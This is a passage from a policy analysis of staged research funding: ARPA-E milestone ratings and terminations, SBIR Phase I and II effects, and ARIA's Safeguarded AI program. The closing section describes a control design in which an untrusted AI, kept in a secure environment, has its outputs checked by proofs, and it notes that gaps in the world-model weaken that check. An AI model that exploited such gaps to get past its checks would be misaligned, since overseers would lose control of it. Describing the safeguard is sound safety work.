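A case from the NIH shows why the interval between reviews matters. In 1980 its reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells because they thought it would almost certainly fail. He put most of his grant into it anyway and had strong evidence within four years. The work later won a Nobel Prize. Capecchi said that the NIH would have stopped his funding if he had not had good data by the end of the grant. With reviews every 12 to 18 months, he could have lost his funding at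 two or three earlier points.

A funder could review progress every year but decide only every few years whether to continue a project. Manso's model favors prompt feedback, and Howard Hughes scientists present their work to one another every year without risking their funding. The funder could also change the targets when the work shows they were wrong, as ARPA-E's program directors can.

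## ARPA-E: how often projects are stopped, changed and scaled up

ARPA-E's program directors can change a project's targets or length, raise or cut its budget, or recommend ending it. The agency records many of these decisions, and it let outside researchers analyze the records from its first six years.

Most of the numbers come from *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Two consultants, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, analyzed the data. In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018), Azoulay, Fuchs and two colleagues drew wider lessons from the same records. All four had worked on the review, so the two publications are not independent checks on each other.

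### A legal duty to end failing projects

Congress authorized ARPA-E in 2007 and first funded it in 2009. The law requires ARPA-E to set and monitor milestones, start projects quickly, and "just as quickly terminate or restructure projects if such milestones are not ..." as quoted in *Insight Issue 2* (2022), a magazine from the cable maker Prysmian. DARPA does this by custom. The law also requires ARPA-E's program directors to recommend restructuring or termination when a project needs it.

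Milestones work only if a program has a measurable goal. ARPA-E's 2010 program on storing electricity for the grid would fund only teams that could project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits only missions with measurable goals and sub-goals. They doubt it would suit a project like the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which aims to revolutionize our understanding of the human brain, because nobody can measure that understanding.

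ARPA-E particularly needs to be able to stop projects because it chooses risky ones. It selected about one in 20 of the teams that submitted a short concept paper. Outside reviewers scored the full proposals, but 49% of the projects ARPA-E chose would not have been selected if it had ranked proposals by score alone. Among proposals with the same average score, program directors were more likely to pick those on which the reviewers disagreed. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) found that the low-scoring choices did about as well on average as the others.

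Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues suggest that choosing projects boldly and managing them closely work best together, and that an agency that copied only the bold selection might do badly. They call this a proposal, and nobody had tested it when they wrote.

### Red, yellow and green

ARPA-E awards averaged $2.3 million, with a maximum of $9.1 million, and initially ran for six months to four years. A typical project is therefore larger than most DARPA seedlings and much smaller than a DARPA program. The team and the program director agree on milestones before work starts.

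The team then reports every quarter, and the director rates the project's technical progress, cost, schedule and overall performance as green, yellow or red. Green means the project is meeting its milestones. Yellow means it has missed some but can recover. Red means it has missed a significant go/no-go milestone and may not be able to recover. Across all projects and quarters, directors rated overall performance green 55% of the time, yellow 38% and red 7%.

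When a team misses a milestone, the director tries to find out why. If the target was too ambitious, the director and the team may lower it, move its date or drop it. If the team met its milestones easily, the director may make the later ones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17% had this happen in at least a quarter of their reporting periods. These figures understate how often milestones changed, because ARPA-E's database did not flag changes to a milestone's target or date.

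The National Academies also published the chance of moving from one rating to another between quarters.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

Projects usually kept the same rating from one quarter to the next. A yellow project was more than twice as likely to improve as to get worse, and a green one almost never went straight to red. A red project had a 34% chance of a better rating the next quarter.

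The table also gives a rough estimate of a project's prospects over a year, if we make the simplifying assumption that each rating depends only on the one before. A red project can be red again two quarters later by staying red or by passing through yellow or green. The probabilities of these routes add up to 0.66 × 0.66 + 0.29 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.01, or 46%. The same calculation over a full year gives the following odds.

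| Rating now | Red a year later | Yellow a year later | Green a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 26% | 46% | 28% |
| Green | 7% | 40% | 53% |

The second row is close to the overall mix of ratings, so the assumption is probably roughly right. A red rating therefore makes another red a year later nearly four times as likely, but most red projects that continued recovered at least to yellow. The odds for all red projects were worse than those in the table, because the table includes only projects that had a next quarter, and ARPA-E had ended some of the worst by then.

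### How many projects ARPA-E ended

ARPA-E terminated 25 of 440 completed projects, or 5.7%, according to the National Academies. The 440 is doubtful, because the same chapter says that ARPA-E had started 471 projects by the end of 2015 and completed only 234. The 440 may include unfinished projects or come from a later count.

The 5.7% rate is right if all 440 projects had finished, but too low if ARPA-E later terminated any that were still running. Dividing the 25 terminations by 234 gives 10.7%, which is probably too high because terminated projects count as finished sooner than those that run their full length. The published numbers support a range of roughly 6% to 11%.

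ARPA-E ended only a minority of the projects that ran into trouble. The National Academies report that 61% of projects never had a red quarter, so 39% had at least one. That is about 172 projects if the figure covers 440, or 91 if it covers 234. Even if all 25 terminated projects were among them, ARPA-E ended only about 15% of them in the first case and 27% in the second.

The other 73% to 85% continued, far above the 36% at which the funder in the worked example began to lose money. However, a red rating at ARPA-E was a less serious sign than a bad seedling result in the example. The bad result left an idea with a 6% chance of working, while many red projects got back on track. These recoveries don't prove that continuing was worth the money, because a better rating is easier to achieve than a technology that works.

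ARPA-E had no fixed rule for ending projects, such as stopping any project after two red quarters in a row. Some projects had several consecutive red quarters and still ran to their planned end. The National Academies defend this discretion with the example of a lead researcher who falls ill for a few months. A rigid rule would then end a sound project for a reason unrelated to the technology. But discretion also lets a director keep a hopeless project going, and the ratings alone would not distinguish it from a sound project with a temporary setback.

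Of the 25 terminated projects, 22 ended on a red rating. This fits the National Academies' view that missed milestones were the most common reason for termination, but it is weak evidence that the decisions were sound. The same director rates a project and recommends ending it, so a director who had already decided to stop a project would naturally rate it red.

### More time, and a little more money

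ARPA-E extended projects much more often than it ended them. On average, it added half a year and $0.2 million to a project. For a project of two to three years, that is about 17% to 25% more time but only about 9% more money, so teams often had to make their budgets last longer.

By a rough calculation, terminating 25 projects would have saved ARPA-E about $29 million, or about 3% of the $1 billion that 440 average projects would cost. This assumes that the terminated projects were of average size and that each ended halfway through its budget. If the average increase of $0.2 million applied to all 440 projects, the increases came to $88 million, about three times the savings. ARPA-E therefore used its quarterly reviews mainly to reshape projects, and terminated them only occasionally, as a last resort.

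*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes these powers as real options. At any quarterly review, ARPA-E's directors can abandon a project or shrink or expand its budget or timeline, whereas the worked example included only the option to stop or continue at a gate. Goldstein and Kearney found that directors changed projects frequently, and changed timelines most often. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues add that both budgets and timelines were more likely to grow than to shrink.

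Directors reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good performance. They were likely to increase the budgets of projects with good ratings and far more likely to terminate those that missed major milestones. This is a sensible way to limit losses, but the best projects may have received less extra support than they deserved. However, a project that is going well may not need more money to finish its planned work.

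Extensions are hard to interpret because a team may get six more months when an unexpected result is worth pursuing or when it has fallen behind. A funder that wants to learn from its own decisions would need to record the reason for each extension.

### Whether ARPA-E cut the right projects

Projects that ARPA-E had shortened or whose budgets it had cut were less likely than other projects of about the same final size to produce research outputs, such as patents and papers, within a few years. For example, a project cut from $3 million to $2 million would be compared with projects that cost $2 million in total.

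Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management, combined with a high tolerance for risk at the start, can make public research funding more productive. The directors may well have identified the weaker projects, but the cut projects would also have done worse if the cuts themselves did the damage. A team that loses the last of three planned years may have bought equipment and trained people for experiments it never ran, whereas a team that planned for two years would have arranged its work to produce something by the end.

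To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what the cut projects would have produced otherwise, which no agency can observe directly. ARPA-E's staff turnover might offer a partial answer. Directors serve three-year terms, and 70% of projects changed director at least once, usually for reasons that probably had little to do with the project. If some incoming directors were much stricter than others, researchers could compare similar projects that happened to get a strict or a lenient one. But with 25 terminations, only large differences would show up.

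After allowing for the type of organization, the size of the award and its planned length, Goldstein and Kearney found that projects that changed directors were no more likely than others to be terminated or to end on a red rating, and were somewhat more likely to file a patent application. A DARPA seedling often needs its original sponsor to turn it into a program, but an ARPA-E project already has its money and milestones, so a new director can take over a working arrangement. Contract staff who stay on also smooth the handover.

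A high-risk funder is also hard to judge by its average project. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues point out that one great success can justify many failures, and that an agency can't measure how often it funds a one-in-a-thousand idea before politicians have to decide on its budget. If ARPA-E had ended one such project by mistake, the loss could outweigh everything it saved by ending others, and it would not appear in a count of patents.

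### Two cancellations in a transistor program

The National Academies studied the SWITCHES program most closely. It aimed to replace silicon in the transistors that control large electric currents, such as those in electric cars and motors. Silicon transistors become increasingly inefficient above about 400 to 500 volts. Other semiconductors can handle higher voltages, but they were expensive and manufacturers had little experience with them. ARPA-E's target was a price below 10 cents per amp for a device rated at 1,200 volts and 100 amps, or less than $10 per device.

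In one program, ARPA-E funded 14 projects, of which 11 used gallium nitride, two used diamond and one used silicon carbide. About half of the teams designed transistors, and the rest worked on better material to build them on. Each project had ten or more contacts a year with the program director's team, including reviews, calls and site visits. ARPA-E cancelled two of the 14 projects within two years, which the National Academies saw as a sign of strong oversight.

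Their account of the program doesn't name the two cancelled projects. Two projects to grow gallium nitride crystals ended in 2015, about a year after they began, while all the others ran until at least 2016. These may be the cancelled projects, or ARPA-E may have planned them to be short.

If they were the cancelled projects, the program's design made stopping them easier, because several other teams were working on the same material by different methods. Two of those teams continued until 2017 and 2018. The transistor designers would still have had something to build on if one line of work ended. DARPA had no such backup when ALASA's propellant exploded.

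The National Academies were more worried about what would happen to successful projects. Most large makers of power electronics were not taking part, so there were few "catchers" to take the technology on. A technology that showed promise after three years would typically need another two to five years of funding before anyone could manufacture it profitably, and most of the companies involved were too small to pay for that.

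### Setting the whole budget aside at the start

How much ARPA-E saves by terminating a project also depends on how it commits money. DARPA usually allocates a program's budget year by year, but ARPA-E sets aside a project's full multiyear budget from the first year's appropriation, according to the National Academies' comparison of the two agencies.

ARPA-E sets the money aside to protect projects already under way, because its own future is uncertain. At the time of the review, Congress could have cut its budget to zero in any year, which was not a realistic threat to DARPA. Setting the money aside also avoids the kind of budget cut that DARPA received in 2007 because it spent slowly.

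The main effect is that an ARPA-E project with its full budget in place continues unless someone decides to end it, whereas a DARPA project stops at the end of a phase unless someone decides to fund the next one. An ARPA-E director who is unsure, busy or about to leave will therefore tend to let a project run. This may be one reason ARPA-E extended so many projects and terminated so few, although nobody has tested this explanation.

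Termination saves money under this system, but less than declining an option does. If ARPA-E ended an average three-year project halfway through, it could save about $1.15 million, minus the cost of closing down the work. It would have to reclaim that money and find another use for it. Under DARPA's arrangement, the agency would still hold the money for the second half.

A funder that commits money in stages can also start more projects than it could afford to finish, because it expects to stop some. ARPA-E gives up this advantage by funding projects in full in advance. Its budget was about $280 million a year at the time of the review, enough to start at most about 120 average projects a year. If it had committed only the first third of each project's budget, it could have started about 360, but it would then have needed money from later budgets to continue the good ones. Because it terminated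 only 6% to 11% of projects, it could not safely have started many more than it did. An agency that rarely stops projects loses little by funding them in full, but doing so makes less sense for a funder that expects half its projects to fail at a gate.

### Scaling up successful projects

ARPA-E tries to prepare its teams to find their next source of funding. It assigns each project an adviser on bringing technology to market, who helps set commercial milestones. In the National Academies' case studies, young companies from universities found this help useful, while experienced companies said it added little. The National Academies committee also warned that milestones for attracting investment could burden a team that had not yet shown that its technology worked.

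Most ARPA-E teams also have to pay part of the cost, typically at least 5% to 20%, though ARPA-E can grant waivers. Supporters see a company's willingness to pay as evidence of real interest. Some former staff thought the requirement kept out small companies and national laboratories, which may have good ideas but no spare money.

The agency went further with SCALEUP, which gives teams from earlier ARPA-E projects additional awards to get their technology ready for manufacturing. *Physics Today* reported on the first awards. By 2021, ARPA-E was putting more emphasis on taking clean technologies to commercial scale and finding private partners, according to Canary Media's *ARPA-E's new focus*. By law, it can spend no more than half of each year's funds on demonstrations with partners outside government, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute.

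Unlike a DARPA option, SCALEUP requires a team to win a new award. This lets ARPA-E compare former projects from many programs and back the best, instead of deciding on each one separately. But a team may have no money while it waits, and it has to write another proposal when it should be preparing for production. No published study seems to show whether SCALEUP teams did better than they would have without the award.

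The best evidence on the gap SCALEUP is meant to fill comes from ARPA-E's earliest startups. *Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups*, by Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, compared 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with three other groups: companies it had rejected, startups in a related government program, and similar clean technology companies. The ARPA-E startups did better on innovation than all three groups. Goldstein told Physics Today that they patented at twice the rate after their awards, even allowing for other influences.

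The ARPA-E startups' business results were less impressive. They did better than the rejected applicants but not significantly better than other clean technology startups. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that, over the companies' first 10 to 15 years, ARPA-E had not fully solved the "valley of death", the period when a promising technology has outgrown research grants but can't yet attract enough private money.

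Comparing the funded startups with rejected applicants may overstate ARPA-E's effect, because ARPA-E may have picked companies that were going to do better anyway. Comparing them with similar companies is a stricter test, but it may understate the effect, because companies that survive without ARPA-E's help may be stronger on average. With only 25 funded startups, the study could also have missed a moderate business advantage. Goldstein and colleagues discuss their work in the context of a White House budget proposal to eliminate ARPA-E on the grounds that private investors were better placed to finance disruptive energy research. The patent results are some evidence against that claim, while the business results suggest that ARPA-E needs private investors or another public funder to help bring technologies to market.

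### The 2026 evaluation

The National Academies published a second evaluation of ARPA-E in August 2026. Its scope included active program management and any changes the agency had made in response to the first review. The evaluation strongly endorsed ARPA-E, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. ARPA-E had given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects since 2009, an average of about $2.5 million each. The projects had led to at least 173 companies, which had raised $15.2 billion from private equity investors.

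The companies raised about 3.6 times what ARPA-E had spent on all its projects. This shows that investors took many of them seriously, but it doesn't show how much they would have raised without ARPA-E. A few large investments may account for much of the total, as often happens with startups.

The evaluation also called on ARPA-E to publish lessons from missed milestones. Even when a project failed completely, these could help another team avoid the same method and help a later program director tell whether the idea had failed for a basic reason or because a component wasn't good enough yet. Such records would also help DARPA when it returns to ideas after technology has advanced.

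In 2017 the National Academies couldn't tell whether changing milestones improved a project's performance, partly because ARPA-E kept no systematic record of why it had changed them. A written reason for each change would also help researchers distinguish extensions given to reward progress from those given to rescue late projects.

Companies may object if the published lessons reveal their methods or discourage investors. The law protects some of their information, including commercialization plans, outside investments and licensing income. ARPA-E could publish the technical reason for a missed target without revealing that information, perhaps after a delay.

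### Cancellations that were not gate decisions

While the evaluation was under way, the Energy Department, ARPA-E's parent, began cancelling awards for reasons largely unrelated to ARPA-E's reviews. Clean Air Task Force's *The High Cost of Retreat* counted 321 grants worth $8 billion that the department had officially terminated and 327 worth $15 billion that it was considering terminating. By comparison, ARPA-E had 25 terminations in its first six or so years.

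Most of the grants came from other parts of the department, but ARPA-E's awards were also under review. In April 2026 the department sent Congress a list of 1,951 awards it intended to keep or modify. *Continued uncertainty* (Clean Air Task Force, 2026) reports that some of them were ARPA-E's. The department may not have cancelled those awards earlier, because 1,667 of the 1,951 had not been on any previous list.

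The planned cancellations also changed after the April list. That list included only 16 of the 340 awards whose cancellation the department announced on October 1, 2025, compared with 268 of the 308 additional awards on a list that reporters obtained six days later. Some awardees therefore spent months preparing to lose money before being told that they might keep it.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright defended the cancellations with reasons that would justify stopping a project at a gate. According to C3 News Magazine, which broadly supported the cuts, he said the projects had missed milestones, would not be economically viable and would lose taxpayers' money. He may well have been right about some of the projects. A large demonstration plant can fail commercially even if the technology works, as the history of Liberty Lifter suggests.

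But the department's later requests went beyond performance, so a team could meet every technical target and still have to give up part of its work. *What Exactly Does "Rescoping" Mean?*, by Boyea, Daly and colleagues (three former department staff and a lawyer), describes how the department asked some awardees to change their projects to fit the administration's priorities. For example, it asked them to drop plans to benefit local communities, remove references to diversity or cut work on solar power.

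The department also stopped responding to some teams that had reached their milestones. According to Latitude Media, it had not acted on milestones designed to release more funding, so projects froze without being terminated. Most awardees who disputed their October termination letters were still waiting six months later. Sublime Systems, which makes low-carbon cement, filed for bankruptcy after the long pause.

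A decision to stop at a gate is evidence about the project, but a cancellation for other reasons doesn't show whether the technology works. Such cancellations also make later gates less effective, because teams that doubt they will be paid for passing have less reason to take a difficult test seriously, and good teams may not apply.

A milder version of this had happened in May 2017, when the department began reviewing all its new financial awards, which delayed ARPA-E's. The department eventually approved nearly all of them, but GAO (2018) interviewed ten project teams and found that the uncertainty had affected their schedules and hiring.

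The department has also become less able to make proper gate decisions. GAO found that the department's office for large demonstration projects was unlikely to be able to conduct in-depth reviews at key decision points. Another office had agreed to do independent assessments, but it lost about 60% of its staff in 2025. ARPA-E's system depends on a director and technical staff who know each project well enough to tell a temporary setback from a failing idea. An agency that loses those people may have to either stop projects without understanding them or let them all continue.

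Congress tried to restrict the cancellations in its 2026 spending law. According to the EFI Foundation (2026), an energy research group, the law bars the department from terminating an award because it no longer serves the agency's goals or priorities. The law still allows the department to end a project that has missed its milestones, so the department could give that as its reason. For ARPA-E's projects, anyone with access to the quarterly ratings could check whether it was true.

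## Small business awards: measured effects of a first and a second stage

The Energy Department also runs the staged awards whose effects economists have measured most carefully, through the Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR). The program gives a small company one award to test an idea and then, if the agency chooses, a larger one to develop it. The department's first awards helped companies a great deal, while its second awards had little measurable effect. These results could justify spending more on first stages and less on second ones, depending on why the second awards did so little.

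### Three phases, two of them funded

Congress created SBIR in 1982, and 11 agencies now run it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Each must set aside 3.2% of the research money it gives to outside organizations. In fiscal 2022 the agencies committed $4.4 billion.

DARPA takes part in the SBIR program through the Defense Department. According to DARPA's *SBIR & STTR Programs Overview*, Phase I typically pays $250,000 for about six months of work to test whether an idea is feasible. Phase II pays about $1.8 million over two to three years to continue the work. In Phase III, the company turns the result into a product without SBIR money, so it has to find funding from a customer, an investor or another government budget.

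Phase I is similar in purpose to a seedling, except that normally only Phase I winners can apply for Phase II. DARPA's *DoD 22.4 Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Annual BAA Proposal Submission Instructions* (2022) left the Phase II decision to the agency's sole discretion, subject to the company's Phase I performance and the money available. On some topics, companies could skip Phase I if they could already document that their idea was feasible.

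SBIR's legal authority expired on September 30, 2025, which stopped new awards across the government, according to Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). A company that finished Phase I during the lapse probably had to wait for Phase II even if its results were good. On April 13, 2026, President Trump signed a law that extends the program through September 30, 2031. The law also lets the larger agencies give up to $30 million to a company that has already won a Phase II award, if the company raises matching funds from private investors or other federal sources.

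### Comparing companies on either side of the cutoff

As with ARPA-E's startups, winners might do better than rejected applicants even if the awards had no effect. Early studies of SBIR disagreed about its effects. Lerner (2000) found that winners grew faster than similar companies, but Wallsten (2000) found that the awards displaced private money.

In *Financing Innovation* (2017), the economist Sabrina Howell estimated the effect of winning an award by comparing companies ranked just above and just below the funding cutoff. Energy Department officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many a separate SBIR office would fund. In a competition with two awards, the second-ranked company won and the third lost, but the third would have won if the office had funded one more. Two such companies should be nearly alike before the award, so any later difference between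 them, averaged over hundreds of competitions, is the effect of winning. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

Howell had rankings for 5,021 applications in 428 competitions between 1995 and 2013. Companies near the cutoff looked alike. In Howell's online appendix to *Financing Innovation*, 9.1% of the lowest-ranked winners and 8.4% of the highest-ranked losers had already raised venture capital, which investors give young companies in exchange for part ownership. Competitions averaged only 11 applicants, so neighbors in the ranking could still differ in ways that Howell could not see.

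Rank barely predicted later success, except perhaps near the bottom of long lists. Similarly, ARPA-E projects with low review scores did about as well as the others. If experts can't tell from a proposal which ideas will work, testing many ideas cheaply is worth more than ranking them carefully.

### What each award added

The figures for venture capital and the chance of revenue come from Howell (2014), *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, a draft of the 2017 article. The other figures come from Howell (2019), *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a later report to the department that also used Census Bureau records.

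| Outcome after the award | Phase I (up to $150,000) | Phase II (up to $1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of raising venture capital | Rose from 10% to 19% | No measurable effect |
| Chance of having any revenue | Rose from 52% to 63% | No measurable effect |
| Amount of revenue | 15% higher | No measurable effect |
| Employees | 19% more | No measurable effect |
| Patents, weighted by how often others cite them | About 2.5 times as many | About twice as many |

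The patent estimates are rough. Howell's 2019 summary describes the Phase I effect as a 250% increase, but the underlying estimate is 2.5 times as many patents, an increase of about 150%. Allowing for chance, the true figure could plausibly be from about 1.7 to 3.8 times as many. A different statistical model, which gives less weight to a few heavily cited companies, estimates an increase of only about 30%.

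The estimated range for Phase II's effect on patents, about 1.2 to 3.8 times, overlaps almost entirely with Phase I's. On patents, the case against Phase II is therefore mainly that it costs more. When Howell estimated both effects together, each award multiplied a company's patents by about 1.4. Applicants averaged 12 citation-weighted patents in the Phase I sample and 20 in the Phase II sample. By a rough calculation, a 40% increase would add about five patents for $150,000 in Phase I and eight for $1 million in Phase II. Phase I would thus add about four times as many per dollar.

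The evidence on Phase II is also weaker. Too few companies applied in each competition for Howell to compare those near a cutoff, so she compared all winners with all losers, which probably makes Phase II look more useful than it was. She still found little effect, which suggests the true effect was small. But with only a few hundred applicants, the study could have missed a moderate one.

### Open and narrow topics at the Air Force

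The Air Force's SBIR program shows that a first stage can also fail. In its conventional topics, the Air Force asks for something very specific, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open topics, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared companies on either side of the cutoff in both kinds of competition. The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won an SBIR award before.

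| Effect of winning Phase I on the chance of | Open topic | Conventional topic |
|---|---|---|
| A later military contract outside SBIR | +11 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Later venture capital | +12 points | No positive effect |
| A later patent | +9 points | No positive effect |
| Repeated SBIR awards | No effect | Higher, but weak evidence |

Open awards paid about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months in the conventional program. The cheaper, shorter first stage did better, although the margins of error are wide.

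Open topics attracted younger companies and more from places like Silicon Valley, which might explain the difference in results. To check, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied to a conventional topic before applying to an open one. Winning an open award still raised their chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was no longer statistically clear after adjusting for company age, size and technology, so it may depend on who applies. Less specific conventional topics also led to more patents.

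The Energy Department's topics often cover a whole branch of energy technology, so they are closer to the Air Force's open topics than to its conventional ones. The department also funds more newcomers. In 2019, about half of its winners had won no awards in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Defense Department. The benefit of an Energy Department award fell by about 20% with each earlier award the company had won from the department. From fiscal 2027, agencies must limit how many SBIR proposals a company can submit, which may curb companies that rely on repeated awards.

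Neither study measured DARPA's own awards. DARPA bases its small business topics on its program managers' needs and connects them to larger programs, so its topics may be as narrow as the Air Force's conventional ones. But a company that meets a program manager's need may have a better chance of a follow-on contract than one that answers a narrow topic when nobody is waiting to use the result.

### Did the prototype answer the question?

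Howell attributes the strong effect of Phase I to the prototype or test it pays for, which shows investors that the technology works. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that makes generators driven by ocean waves, won its first Phase I award in May 2011 to test the reliability of its design. That November it raised $1.6 million from venture investors, and its chief executive credited the test results. If a small test settles the main doubt about a technology, there is less left to prove with a larger award.

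Howell rejects two other explanations. One is that the award certifies a company's quality to investors. Officials' rankings barely predicted success, so investors had little reason to trust them, and nearly all of the 30 or so venture investors she interviewed said the award did not serve this purpose. The other is that companies simply benefit from the cash. If that were so, Phase II, with almost seven times the money, should have had a larger effect.

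The argument about cash is less convincing because it assumes that Phase I and Phase II applicants were comparable. If the most promising companies had already left, Phase II could look weak even if the money helped. Howell's appendix also shows that a Phase I award raised a company's chance of getting venture capital by about 9 percentage points in 2008 and 2009, when it paid $100,000, and by 18 points in the next two years, when it paid $150,000. The extra money may have bought better prototypes or simply kept companies going for longer, and investment conditions also changed between the two periods.

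There is also some evidence for the certificate explanation. Levratto and Quignon (2021), in *Innovation Performance and the Signal Effect*, found that winners of a European program's proof-of-concept grants received more credit than similar companies, which they took as a sign that the grants reassured investors. This method is weaker than comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff for an award.

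The Air Force's open Phase I awards paid for a report, so a prototype can't explain their results. Each company used its three months to look for someone in the Air Force who might buy its technology, and investors could then see a potential customer. Both agencies' first stages cheaply reduced an important doubt, about whether the technology worked in the Energy Department's case and about whether anyone wanted it in the Air Force's.

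### Or did the best companies leave?

About 37% of the Energy Department's Phase I winners never applied for Phase II. Howell gives four reasons, based on interviews. Some companies had sold more than half their shares to investors, which made them ineligible. Others had changed their business plans, had enough private money that the paperwork wasn't worth it, or had found that their idea didn't work.

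The following table uses Howell's percentages to show what happened to 100 typical Phase I winners.

| | Raised venture capital within two years | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied for Phase II | 5 | 58 | 63 |
| Did not apply | 7 | 30 | 37 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

More than half of the companies that quickly raised venture capital skipped Phase II, so the department lost many of the companies that investors liked best. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, Howell attributes this to the eligibility rules. These rules differ between agencies, and DARPA's 2022 instructions let companies apply even if several venture funds together owned most of their shares.

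But 30 of the 37 companies that did not apply had not raised venture capital within two years. If many of them stopped because their ideas had failed, the applicants would have been a stronger group without them. The 58 applicants without venture capital should also have had the most to gain from Phase II, since Phase I helped most when companies were short of money. The departures therefore explain only part of Phase II's weak effect, unless most applicants had poor prospects.

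Slow payment may have contributed to both problems. Phase I work was meant to take nine months, but Phase II money arrived in two installments, about two and three years after the Phase I award. More than two-thirds of Phase I's effect on venture capital came within the first two years. By the time the department paid for Phase II, investors had already chosen many of the companies they wanted. A quicker decision might have kept more of those companies in the program, or let the department fund useful work while investors were still deciding.

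Howell and colleagues found no effect from winning an Air Force Phase II award, but they suggest that the prospect of one, worth about $830,000 on average, could have made investors more willing to back Phase I winners. The head of the Energy Department office's SBIR program thought Phase II gave companies a strong reason to apply for Phase I. A funder that abolished its second stage could therefore make its first stage less effective.

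In the 2014 draft, Howell recommended moving money from Phase II to Phase I. In the 2019 report, Howell calculated that the $112 million the department spent on 111 Phase II awards in 2012 could have paid for about 750 more Phase I awards, but said this was not a recommendation.

### Research with no investors waiting

In SBIR, private investors often learned from the first stage and paid for the next, whereas in the worked example the funder that learned from the seedling also paid for the program. A prototype that cost the government $150,000 was valuable partly because investors were ready to act on it. Much alignment research has no product to sell, so a convincing first result might attract no investor. The original funder would then have to pay for the second stage or find another grant-maker that would. A plan to make many small first awards and few larger ones could therefore produce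 promising results that nobody followed up.

If Phase II looked weak because the best companies had left the program for private money, its results are a poor guide to a field where teams can't get private money. The strongest teams in that field would still need the second award, so it might do far more good than it did at the Energy Department.

The effects would also be harder to measure, because venture capital and revenue are poor measures of research meant to benefit people outside the team doing it. Even for energy companies, they miss much of the benefit. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* estimates that for every patent produced by companies with Energy Department grants, others who benefited from the work produced three more.

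A grant-maker could still copy Howell's method if it ranked proposals before deciding how many to fund, kept the rankings and tracked the applicants it turned down. It would also need many applicants. With 20 awards a year in a single competition, only one winner and one loser a year would be next to the cutoff, so it would take decades to collect even a tenth as many pairs as Howell had.

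## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: an alignment program that cancelled its second phase

An alignment funder that makes 20 awards a year has to learn mostly from individual cases, such as one in which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) stopped between stages. In 2025 ARIA paid several teams to plan a new research organization and intended to give the best team £18 million, but it cancelled the award before choosing a winner. It had come to expect that AI companies would soon produce much of what it wanted to buy, and it did not blame the teams.

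### ARIA and its opportunity seeds

Parliament created ARIA to fund ambitious research that might lead to breakthroughs, and the agency works much as DARPA does. Each program has a director who chooses its projects and can change its course. Experts inside and outside ARIA review the proposals, but the director weighs the proposals as a portfolio and has to justify the choices only within ARIA. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, previously led a DARPA program that built software with mathematical proofs of its security.

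ARIA also funds small projects outside its programs. According to ARIA's *Opportunity seeds*, each seed provides up to an initial £500,000 for speculative research in one of the agency's chosen fields. A DARPA seedling costs about the same, but ARIA does not present its seeds as candidates for programs. Eleven current seeds are about proving where physical things come from. One team wants to print markers deep inside a component, and another wants two undersea robots to derive a shared secret from the water between them. ARIA hopes the group will help establish a new field.

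In the terms of the worked example, a seed is a small payment with no larger purchase attached. ARIA describes the £500,000 as an initial sum, so it can still give a team more money after a good result, but it does not say what the team must show to get it.

### Checking an AI system's work with a proof

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million program that began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to make it possible to use powerful AI where mistakes are dangerous, without having to trust the AI. The original plan for controlling something like an electricity grid had four steps:

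1. Human experts, helped by AI assistants, write a "world-model", which is a mathematical description of the grid. They also write a safety specification that states exactly what must not happen.
2. A powerful AI system, which the operators keep in a secure environment, designs a controller for the grid and a proof that the controller meets the specification.
3. A much simpler program checks the proof. Because the world is uncertain, the proof may only put a limit on the probability of breaking the specification, and the program rejects any plan whose limit is too high.
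4. If the check fails, a backup controller takes over. It performs less well but is safe in a wider range of situations.

ARIA calls the system that does this a gatekeeper. It relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find, so nobody needs to understand how the AI arrived at its answer. The first step is the weak point, because if the experts leave something important out of the world-model, a valid proof may guarantee little about the real grid. Nora Ammann, who now directs the program, concedes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting specifications right for real systems remains hard.

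The program also had a political aim. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that the original program was meant to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. This would reduce the risks from advanced AI in general and also make power grids safer.

ARIA divided the work into three areas. It later dropped one and renumbered the others, so names are clearer than ARIA's numbers.

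| Area | Job | Original stages |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | A mathematical language for world-models and proofs, software to store and check them, and interfaces for human experts | Theory first, with a full specification of the language by September 2026, then software by August or September 2027 |
| Machine learning | AI systems that help to write world-models, find proofs and design controllers | Plans in 2025, then one £18 million award for 2026 and 2027 |
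| Applications | Products for fields such as energy, transport and healthcare | Early projects, then two to four fields from July 2026, with products by the end of 2027 |
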